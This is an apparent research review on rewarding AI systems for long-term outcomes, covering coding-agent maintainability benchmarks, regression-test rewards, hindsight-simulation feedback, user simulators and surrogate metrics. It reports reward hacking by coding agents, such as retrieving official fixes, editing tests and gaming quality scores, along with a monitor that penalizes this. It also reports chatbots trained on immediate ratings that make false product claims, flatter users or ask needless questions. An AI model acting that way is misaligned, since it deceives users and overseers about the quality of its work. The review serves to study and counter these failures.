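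The answer could be different over longer sequences of tasks. Half of the projects in SWE-Maintain had fewer than about 1,700 lines of code, and the developers' changes typically touched only 17 lines. An agent can read a small program in full, however messy it is, and a bad design has little time to cause problems over three tasks. The same AI system also always did the later work. No human engineer in the study had to read the code, and one might find it much harder to follow.

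In one of the projects, code that passed its tests caused failures later. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks a function that the library used. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the shared replacement, so on the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version. Measuring erosion and verbosity would have done little to predict these failures, because the agent's change was too narrow rather than untidy.

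Researchers can at least stop erosion from growing. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their functions as they worked. This kept erosion on SlopCodeBench at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, and the agents revisited 87 to 94 percent of the flagged functions. The paper cautions that any effect on correctness may not show up in programs this small.

### Costs that ordinary tests miss

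Tests of behavior cannot detect bad design in code that works today. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every solution to pass a hidden check of its structure as well as tests of its behavior. The benchmark has 21 small C++ projects, each built around one design problem, such as whether the agent reuses existing code or writes a second copy.

In the simplest example, the agent extends an addition function to more and more types of number. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. A single generic definition would have worked for every type, including any added later. Both solutions pass the ordinary tests, but only the generic one passes the structural check.

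Overall, 13.3 percent of results passed the ordinary tests and failed the structural check. The average combination solved 36.2 percent of the problems and the best solved 57.1 percent. Problems that required keeping modules independent were the hardest, with a pass rate of 4.3 percent. The structural checks reflect widely shared advice on software design, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much extra work the rejected designs would cause.

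Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, did measure extra work, but for a different kind of debt, outdated instructions. Many projects contain a file of instructions that coding agents read at the start of every session. If a folder moves and nobody updates the file, every later agent may look in the wrong place. The researchers took three outdated instructions from real projects and had two models fix 22 bugs with each instruction outdated, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs.

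Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two more actions per run with an outdated test command than with the correct one, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The researchers detected no extra effort for the other model or for the other two instructions. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, and none corrected the file.

If the reward covers only the current session, an agent has no reason to correct the file, even though the correction takes one line and would help every later session. Penalizing the agent for each action would make this worse.

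### Regression tests as a reward

Researchers who train coding agents mostly reward the quality of the current result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and identifies five types of reward: results from running the code, test coverage, similarity to a reference solution, success in finding relevant code, and human or AI preferences. None depends on how later tasks turn out. The benchmarks described above do cover later tasks or design, but they test agents that have already been trained, so they cannot show whether a reward for regression tests, tidiness or later success would produce agents whose code is easier to extend.

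A reward based on regression tests, which check that earlier features still work, is the easiest of these to add. An agent could earn 1 point if its change passes both the new tests and all the old ones, and 0 otherwise. The new tests have to be included because an agent could pass the old ones without changing anything.

Inherited failures make this rule harder to use. In SWE-Maintain, agents that started from their own failing code met the full standard only 1.9 percent of the time. Nearly every attempt would earn 0, so the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. If the rule instead ignored tests that were already failing, the agent would have no reason to repair them. A separate bonus for each repaired test would give it a reason, but an agent working through a chain of tasks could then break a test on one task and repair it on the next to collect the bonus. To prevent this, the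 penalty for breaking a test would have to be at least as large as the bonus for repairing it.

Old tests can also become wrong when developers change a feature on purpose. Pan and colleagues had to retire some earlier tests in six of their sequences for this reason. A training program that kept such tests would penalize agents for following instructions.

An agent can cheat on tests by editing them, by writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or by finding the official solution. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studied such behavior during the training of the team's coding models. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and switched off internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3 percent of training runs, and 72.3 percent of those runs passed the tests, compared with 60.0 percent overall. Ordinary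 reinforcement learning would therefore make retrieving solutions more common.

The team addressed this with a monitor that checked each run for suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found them. They regularly examined new runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three sets of software issues.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
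|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, no suspicious action | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed tests, suspicious action | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor passed the tests more often in total, so anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse agent. But the team used the monitor both to train the agents and to count their cheating, so any trick the monitor missed would appear in the table as an honest success.

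More regression tests would make it harder for an agent to write code that works only for the test inputs, because it would have to get many more cases right. They would not stop the agent from looking up the official solution, which passes the old tests too. If the agent writes some of the tests itself, it can also make them easy to pass.

### Quality scores as a reward

Penalizing erosion or verbosity takes little compute, because a program can calculate both in seconds. Like an impact penalty, the penalty needs a weight. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each checkpoint that passes every test, minus w times the erosion of its code. GPT 5.5 would average 0.148 − 0.49w with the plain prompt and 0.092 − 0.21w with the quality prompt. The two are equal at w = 0.2. At any higher weight, training would favor the tidier code from the quality prompt, even though it passes every test about 38%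 less often.

One safeguard is to count quality only when the code works. Masud and colleagues describe a similar method, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a preference score for the model's reasoning only after the code has passed its tests. Applying the same rule to tidiness would stop an agent from earning points for a tidy program that fails, but not from gaming the quality score itself.

The erosion formula is easy to game. In the example above, the large function has a CC of 22 and makes up most of the program's mass. An agent could split it into three functions with a CC of 8 each, all under the limit of 10, and erosion would fall from 0.81 to 0. This is an improvement if the splits follow the program's logic. But erosion would also fall to 0 if the agent split the function at arbitrary points and the three pieces had to pass a dozen variables to one another, which would make the code harder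 to read than before.

Useless code can lower erosion as well. Adding three functions that nothing calls, each 100 lines long with a CC of 10, would add 300 to the total mass and bring erosion down to 220/570, or 0.39. Verbosity would count these functions only if they duplicated other code or matched one of the patterns it measures.

More specific checks have similar gaps. In one Needle in the Repo problem, the agent should reuse the project's existing code for validating numbers. Among other signs of duplication, the hidden check looks for two common C++ functions that a duplicate validator would probably use. Zhu and colleagues intend these checks only for the project they wrote them for, where the checks work because the agent has no reason to evade them. An agent trained to pass the check could write the duplicate with a different function.

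A language model could judge quality more flexibly, but it might reward length. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges given the source code and screenshots scored longer code higher, and the models learned to write more and more of it. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser did not have this effect, but it graded how the page behaved, so it would not detect code that is hard to maintain.

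*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes two ways that existing training methods may cause some verbosity. Models that score answers according to human preferences tend to give longer ones higher scores, and a flaw in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. According to the review, nobody had directly tested how either effect changes code quality. If they do matter, correcting them would be safer than adding a penalty that the agent can exploit.

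### Success on later tasks as a reward

The most direct reward is to have an agent attempt later tasks on the changed code and count how many it solves. This covers causes of trouble that nobody thought to measure, such as the overly narrow fix in the scheduling library. SWE-Maintain also provides a natural comparison:

reward = success rate from the agent's code − success rate from the developers' code

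The second number corrects for the difficulty of the later tasks, as the baseline does in CODESKILL.

The drawback is that later success rates are noisy. Suppose two patches lead to rates near 50 percent that differ by 5.6 points, the average loss in SWE-Maintain. With n later runs per patch, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), so the difference reaches two standard errors at about 640 runs per patch. At $1.51 per run, the average cost of a SlopCodeBench checkpoint for GPT 5.5, that is almost $1,000 per patch. Training doesn't require a reliable result for every comparison, because errors average out over many patches, but it would still need many later runs.

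Regression tests could reduce the number of extra runs by screening out broken patches first. In SWE-Maintain, though, patches that passed this screening did about as well as the developers' code, so differences would be small and even harder to detect. The extra runs would make more sense for large projects and long sequences, where design has more time to affect later work.

The agent could also game the measure of success on later tasks. If the same agent does those tasks, it could leave itself the answers, for instance by copying a solution it found online into a code comment. It might also develop a style that only it can work with. Giving the later tasks to a separate, frozen agent would make a private style less useful, but that agent could still read the comment. Using several different agents, and occasionally a human engineer, would better show whether the code is easy for others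 to change.

An agent that can guess the later tasks could also build the features in advance. In SWE-Maintain, among tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, the odds of success were about twice as high when the preceding change had touched the functions needed for the task. Building ahead is sometimes good planning, but if the training tasks are predictable, an agent could learn to fill every program with features that nobody has asked for. Drawing the later tasks at random from a large hidden set would make them harder to guess, and including tasks that remove or replace features would make unnecessary code a disadvantage.

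## Feedback given after the consequences are known

A training program can run later coding tasks on a computer, but the consequences of an AI system's advice depend on what a person does with it and may take months to appear. Developers therefore usually ask for a rating straight away. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Hindsight feedback* is a judgment that the evaluator makes after seeing the real or simulated consequences.

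### How an answer can distort its own rating

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself may be their main source of information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for raising people's expectations, even when those expectations are false.

In one example, a simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot has the product details. Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't stated. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight feedback recommended C.

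Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Let U(s, z) be the total discounted benefit that a customer can expect if the world is in state s and the conversation has left the customer in the state of mind z. Then

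foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that the customer believes possible

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that a separate model of the world predicts

The customer's state of mind matters in both formulas because it determines what the customer buys. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase looks.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to this customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that B lacks 8K, but the chatbot's false claim leaves the customer 95 percent sure that B has it. The conversation then has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and a hindsight value of −1. If the customer trusts an honest recommendation of C just as much, its foresight value is also 0.9, but its hindsight value is 1. A customer rating the answers immediately would rate them equally, and B's lower price could easily lead the customer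 to rate the false one higher.

*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) applies this idea in four steps. The chatbot talks to a real or simulated customer, the customer acts on the advice, a language model simulates the outcome, and an evaluator judges the conversation knowing that outcome. Training then continues as in RLHF.

The prompt for simulating the outcome must leave out the conversation. If it included the claim that B has 8K, the language model might well describe a customer enjoying 8K films on it, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for the false claim. When the prompt contains just the product details and the purchase, the chatbot's words can affect the outcome only by changing what the customer does.

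A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If the benefit at each step varies by at most D, Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only what happens after the simulation stops, and assumes the simulation is correct up to that point.

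### Experiments with shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues published the final paper in July 2026, in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained two small and much older chatbots, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations, so no human gave feedback during training.

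The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each scenario had three options with a price and eight features, and each setting had 10,000 comparisons between conversations for training. The researchers measured *true utility* as follows:

- 0 if the customer chooses nothing
- −1 if the chosen option lacks the feature the customer requires
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

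In the television example, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. PPO (proximal policy optimization) first fits a reward model to them, then trains the chatbot to score well on it.

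| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Customers of the PPO-trained chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been much better off buying nothing. Hindsight training raised average utility to 0.18, which is positive but still modest. The highest possible average is below 1 because in some scenarios no option has the required feature.

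With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K. Full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, reveals everything. It closely aligned satisfaction with utility. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and partial hindsight raised utility.

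The outcomes in these experiments were unusually easy to simulate. Whether a purchase suits the customer depends mainly on one feature and the price, and both are in the product details. There is no similar list of what determines the effects of medical or career advice.

### Tests with people and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person had to find a product with a particular feature and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product.

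| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots.

The purchases were fictional, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and there were only ten scenarios. People who bought nothing learned nothing about the outcome, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower the rating. If training feedback works the same way, it won't reflect the harm done by overcautious advice.

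In a separate check on the simulated evaluator, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, because a model that agreed with the majority only three times out of four would still match all ten about 6 percent of the time.

The effects of training on shopping conversations also carried over to unrelated tests.

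| Test of Llama-3-8B | Before training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Average accuracy on another set of tests for made-up content | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Refusing questions about private information | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| Shift in answers when the user's preferences change (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

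The researchers report no error margins for these scores, and some of the differences are small. But immediate feedback made the model worse on all four measures and hindsight feedback made it better on all four, which suggests that the training also affected the model's honesty outside shopping.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, also simulates the consequences of a reply, but only up to the end of the conversation. It scores each simulated conversation as

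task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

The second term penalizes conversation length by λ per token, up to 1 point. A language model gives the engagement score, which is between 0 and 1. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant must discover.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. A reward for task success alone gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question doesn't yet complete the task. When the reward includes the next two or three turns, the question scores far higher because it leads to correct code.

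The simulated user has to read the conversation to take part, so a false claim can mislead it. CollabLLM protects against this mainly by using a reference solution: the right answer to a mathematics problem, tests for a program, or the original article the user is trying to recreate. A wrong answer earns nothing for task success even if it satisfies the simulated user, but the engagement score has no such safeguard.

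In the study with 201 people, 56.9 percent of those who wrote with CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3 percent of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users finished 15.6 percent faster than people whose assistant had only a prompt telling it to ask questions. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Another test points to the same weakness. On ambiguous questions, training raised the share of replies that asked for clarification from 16.3 to 52.8 percent. On clear questions, the share that failed to answer directly also rose, from 9.6 to 27.7 percent. This may be because a simulated user answers every question patiently, so a needless question has little downside beyond the extra tokens.

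CollabLLM also leaves out what happens after the conversation. A job application that reads well gets full marks even if the user loses an interview because of it.

### When the simulation leaves out a harm

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcome are fairly harmless, because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer and the chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting them. This is true of any single purchase, but the chatbot also influences which product the customer buys, so training can teach it to recommend whatever the simulation overrates.

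Suppose laptop X is worth 6 points to a customer. Laptop Y would be worth 7, but its battery fails after a year, which lowers its value to 4. If the simulation never includes battery failures, Y scores 7, and training favors a chatbot that recommends Y. The chatbot can describe both laptops truthfully and still earn a higher reward for the worse advice. Keeping the conversation out of the simulation removes the reward for false claims, but training can still reward the chatbot for exploiting outcomes the simulation omits.

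Averaging more simulations reduces random variation but doesn't account for the battery failure that the simulation leaves out. Choosing among more options makes the problem worse. If the options are equally good and the simulation's fixed errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options is overrated by about 0.8 on average, and the best-looking of a hundred by about 2.5.

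The utility measure can miss consequences too. In RLHS, it covers only the customer, so harm to anyone else does not affect the reward. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a proof of concept that simulates how a model's advice might affect society and uses the results to retrain the model. This approach could make the reward account for more harms, but only those that the simulating model can predict.

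### How well simulated users stand in for people

The simulated person, like the simulated outcome, can be wrong. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of the same three-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The judges and the training method stayed the same.

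The table shows each assistant's reward, from 0 to 100, with each simulated user. The last column shows how often people preferred that assistant's replies to those of the untrained assistant.

| Assistant | Reward with role-playing model | Reward with model of real users | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | (comparison) |
| Trained with role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
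| Trained with model of real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing model added 20 points when the assistant talked to that model and 12 points when it talked to the other model, but had no detectable benefit when it talked to people (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9 percent). Testing with a second simulated user would therefore have shown that the first result was inflated, but not that people would notice no improvement.

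The human comparison, modeled on the study by Wu and colleagues, involved 283 people doing writing tasks. The results don't refute CollabLLM, whose simulated user also played a role. CollabLLM trained a larger assistant and rewarded task success against a reference, while Suh and colleagues relied on language-model judges alone. People in the newer study also chose between replies immediately at every turn, so the study tests how realistic the simulated users were, not whether the advice turned out well.

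Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as language models do, because better models should predict outcomes more accurately. Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using stronger models, up to 32 billion parameters, to simulate users. But with a simulator trained on real messages, increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements the assistant met on a set of real requests from 60.7 to 64.8 percent.

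*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

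The models also rated the agents too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings, for instance, were too high overall by 18 percent of the scale. An evaluator with this bias might give a high rating even when the simulation includes a bad outcome.

Training on real messages did not always produce a good score. UserLM-8B, which was trained on the same kind of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used, scored only 62.0. It is a small model, and messages to a general chatbot may teach it little about how people change a flight booking. Developers would probably need data from real people in the setting where the assistant will be used.

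### Waiting for real outcomes

Feedback based on real outcomes doesn't contain the errors of a simulation, but it arrives late. A chatbot may give the same bad advice to thousands of people before the first result comes in, and by then its developers may have replaced the chatbot.

Real outcomes can also be misleading because the people who receive one kind of reply differ from those who receive another. Suppose an assistant usually asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear, and that asking helps with both clear and unclear requests.

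| Request | Success without question | Success with question | Share of all questions asked | Share of all direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 92% | 10% | 90% |
| Unclear | 40% | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Overall | 85.0% | 63.2% | | |

Training on the overall figures would teach the assistant to stop asking. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Developers can avoid it by choosing at random which reply a user gets, but then they must sometimes give a reply they expect to be worse. A simulation can restart the same conversation with each reply, which makes the comparison fair without experimenting on users.

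The ethical problem is harder to avoid. Somebody has to follow dangerous medical advice before a model can learn from real outcomes that it is dangerous. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly for this reason. Training on records of past decisions puts nobody at new risk, but it brings back the confounding, and the records may contain no case like the one at hand.

Some real evidence of a reply's consequences arrives within minutes, in the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from these messages, such as a complaint that the code doesn't run. The method needs no separate ratings because it trains on how the follow-up message changes the probabilities the model assigns to replies. A proof that this serves what users want relies on strong assumptions, including that users choose their messages according to how well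 the conversation is going for them. A follow-up message also comes too early to reflect many consequences, so the customer who bought television B would probably still write to say thank you.

### Provisional rewards

Developers can give a provisional reward immediately, based on a guess about the consequences, and revise it as they learn what happened.

When Spotify, the audio streaming service, recommends a new podcast, the goal is for listeners to keep coming back over 60 days, but a new podcast has no 60-day results yet. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses data on older podcasts to learn how early listening relates to the final result. The system then estimates each new podcast's 60-day result and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both every day.

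A simplified version with one listener shows how the update works. Let μ be the average 60-day result, σ its standard deviation, and ρ (rho) its correlation with listening so far. If the listener is k standard deviations above average so far, then

estimate = μ + ρ × σ × k

remaining uncertainty = σ × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose listeners return on 20 of the 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and this listener is one standard deviation above average throughout. A correlation of 0.6 after a week gives an estimate of 26 days, give or take 8, and a correlation of 0.9 after a month gives 29 days, give or take 4.4. On day 60, the actual result replaces the estimate.

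For each podcast, the system draws a random value from the range of plausible results, then recommends the podcast with the highest value. A podcast whose results are still uncertain can therefore be recommended even after a weak first week. Zhang and colleagues prove that the benefit of using early signals depends on how much they reveal about the final result. In a live test at Spotify, recommendations that used these signals did better than those that didn't.

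Revising rewards is more complicated for a language model, because training has already changed the model by the time the consequences are known. In basic policy-gradient training, the size of an update is proportional to the reward. If a reply was given a reward of 8 and later consequences show it should have been 3, a second update with a reward of −5 corrects the total. But the model may now be more or less likely to give that reply, so the second update must also be multiplied by the reply's current probability divided by its original probability. A simpler option is to correct the stored rating and retrain the reward model for the next round. With either method, later consequences affect training even when each conversation is short, which can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

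The first reward and its revisions add up to the final value, so a misleading answer brings no lasting gain if the news always arrives. Often it doesn't, because many disappointed customers never complain. Suppose the false claim about television B earns a provisional reward of 0.9, which falls to −1 if the customer reports the problem. If 30 percent do, the average reward is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.33

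An honest answer gets a reward of 0 if the customer buys nothing, so training would still favor the false claim. That would change only if more than about 47 percent of customers reported the problem. Developers could correct for this by following up with a random sample of customers and using their results to estimate the outcomes of those who never reported back.

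## Short-term measures used in place of long-term benefit

When developers can neither wait for the real outcome nor simulate it, they can reward an early measure that usually predicts it. Statisticians call such a measure a *surrogate*. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumor size as a surrogate for survival, because a trial may end years before anyone knows how long the patients will live. A chatbot's developers might use thumbs-up ratings, or whether people come back the following week.

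### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

A surrogate can stand in for the outcome if the action affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Knowing which action was taken then doesn't improve a prediction of the outcome made from the surrogate's value. Tumor size doesn't meet this condition when a drug shrinks tumors but damages the heart. Test results don't meet it in the scheduling-library example, where the agent's narrow fix passed its tests but made later code fail.

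A single measure rarely captures every effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their index is the average long-term outcome Y among people with the same early measures S and the same background X:

index = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers first use older records that contain both the early measures and the long-term outcome to estimate how the measures predict the outcome. They then calculate this prediction, called the index, for everyone in a new experiment and compare the people who received the treatment with those who did not. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on graduation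 is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The prediction is correct only if the two groups in the experiment are comparable, the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, and those measures predict the outcome the same way in the experiment as in the older records. Random assignment makes the groups comparable. Researchers cannot confirm from these data that the treatment works only through the early measures, because the older records don't show who received the treatment and the experiment doesn't yet show the outcome.

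Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California. Researchers in Riverside randomly assigned 5,445 people to the program or a control group and followed them for nine years. The program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Without using the later Riverside results, Athey and colleagues fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other places and tried to estimate that average effect from early data. The table compares the index with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far will continue.

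| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the effect so far continues | Estimate from surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple estimate was still too high after six years. The index was nearly right after a year and a half. With nine months of data or less, it was too low, and a direct check for those periods showed that the program affected employment in ways the early measures did not capture. One program is not much evidence, and Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

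### The surrogate paradox

An action can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when the two are closely linked and tend to rise together. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) analyzes this problem, which is called the *surrogate paradox*.

This can happen when the action also affects the outcome in another way. Suppose that each extra minute per day that people spend on a video service raises the share who stay for a year by 0.5 percentage points. Misleading titles add 4 minutes, so the predicted gain is 2 points. If the titles also annoy people, and that annoyance lowers the share by 3 points, the net effect is a loss of 1 point.

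Confounding makes such errors more likely. People with a lot of free time watch more and also stay longer, so in older records watching appears to produce loyalty that actually comes from free time. If a minute of watching adds only 0.1 points, the misleading titles gain 0.4 points, and an annoyance that subtracts just 1 point is enough to reverse the result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this pattern on online platforms, where engagement can rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases where researchers cannot measure the confounding factors.

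Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a change leads nine people to spend one more hour a week on a learning app, reviewing lessons they already know, while a tenth person gives up five hours a week of lessons he needs. Total study time rises by four hours a week, so the average rises too, but the group learns less.

### Choosing the highest score

Even a surrogate with no such bias disappoints people who pick the option with the highest score, because that option probably owes part of its score to luck. Suppose the score is the true benefit B plus independent noise N, and both follow normal distributions centered on zero. The best prediction of the benefit from a score p is then

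E[B | score = p] = p × Var(B) / [Var(B) + Var(N)]

The fraction is the covariance of benefit and score divided by the variance of the score. If benefit and noise have the same spread, it is 1/2, so an option that scores 10 has an expected benefit of 5. If the noise has three times the spread of the benefit, its variance is nine times as large, so the fraction is 1/10 and the expected benefit is 1.

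A designer who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the noise. Suppose the options' benefits have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An option that scores 6 on a measure with a noise variance of 9 has an expected benefit of 0.6. An option that scores only 2 on a measure with a noise variance of 1 is the better choice, because its expected benefit is 1. Because this correction is possible, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the problem of noisy scores the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. If all the scores are equally noisy, though, the correction shrinks all the estimates without changing their order.

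### Why optimization does worse

With independent normal noise, a higher score always means a higher expected benefit. Searching harder for high scores may bring less benefit than hoped, but it never lowers the expected benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that with real reward models, searching harder can lower it.

They had a large reward model play the part of the human judges, which made "true" quality cheap to measure, and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For the best of n answers, the gain in true quality closely followed

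gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaked when choosing the best of about 32 answers, it would fall back to its starting level when choosing the best of about 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

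One explanation is that the errors don't follow a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common relative to large benefits.

The table gives an invented example in which benefit has a standard deviation of 1. In the first two columns, the noise is normally distributed. In the last two, the score is exact except that one option in a thousand has a loophole that adds 20 points. Each entry is the average true benefit of the highest-scoring option.

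| Options searched | Noise as wide as benefit | Noise three times as wide | Rare loophole | Rare loophole that does 3 points of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The score with the rare loophole looks like the best of the four measures in a small search. But a search through 1,000 options has a 63 percent chance of including at least one loophole, and the search then always selects one. A test on a few hundred typical answers could easily miss the loophole.

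Errors can also do harm when they tend to be larger for worse options, as when the most misleading titles attract the most clicks. If the covariance between benefit and error is c, the fraction in the formula becomes

[Var(B) + c] / [Var(B) + Var(N) + 2c]

If benefit has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 9 and their correlation is −0.5, then c is −1.5 and the fraction is −0.07, so a higher score predicts a slightly lower benefit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that this cannot happen when both are normally distributed and benefit varies more than the error.

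Training also does more than choose from a fixed list of options, because it changes the policy that produces them. Older records may show that people give a thumbs-up mostly to correct answers. If a chatbot learns to flatter people, it gets a thumbs-up for a different reason, and the old link between approval and correctness no longer holds. In the terms of Athey and colleagues, the new data are no longer comparable with the records used to build the index.

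### Evidence from online platforms

Large platforms have a lot of experience with surrogates. They run more than 10,000 experiments a year, many for two weeks or less, although they care about results months away. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 such platforms.

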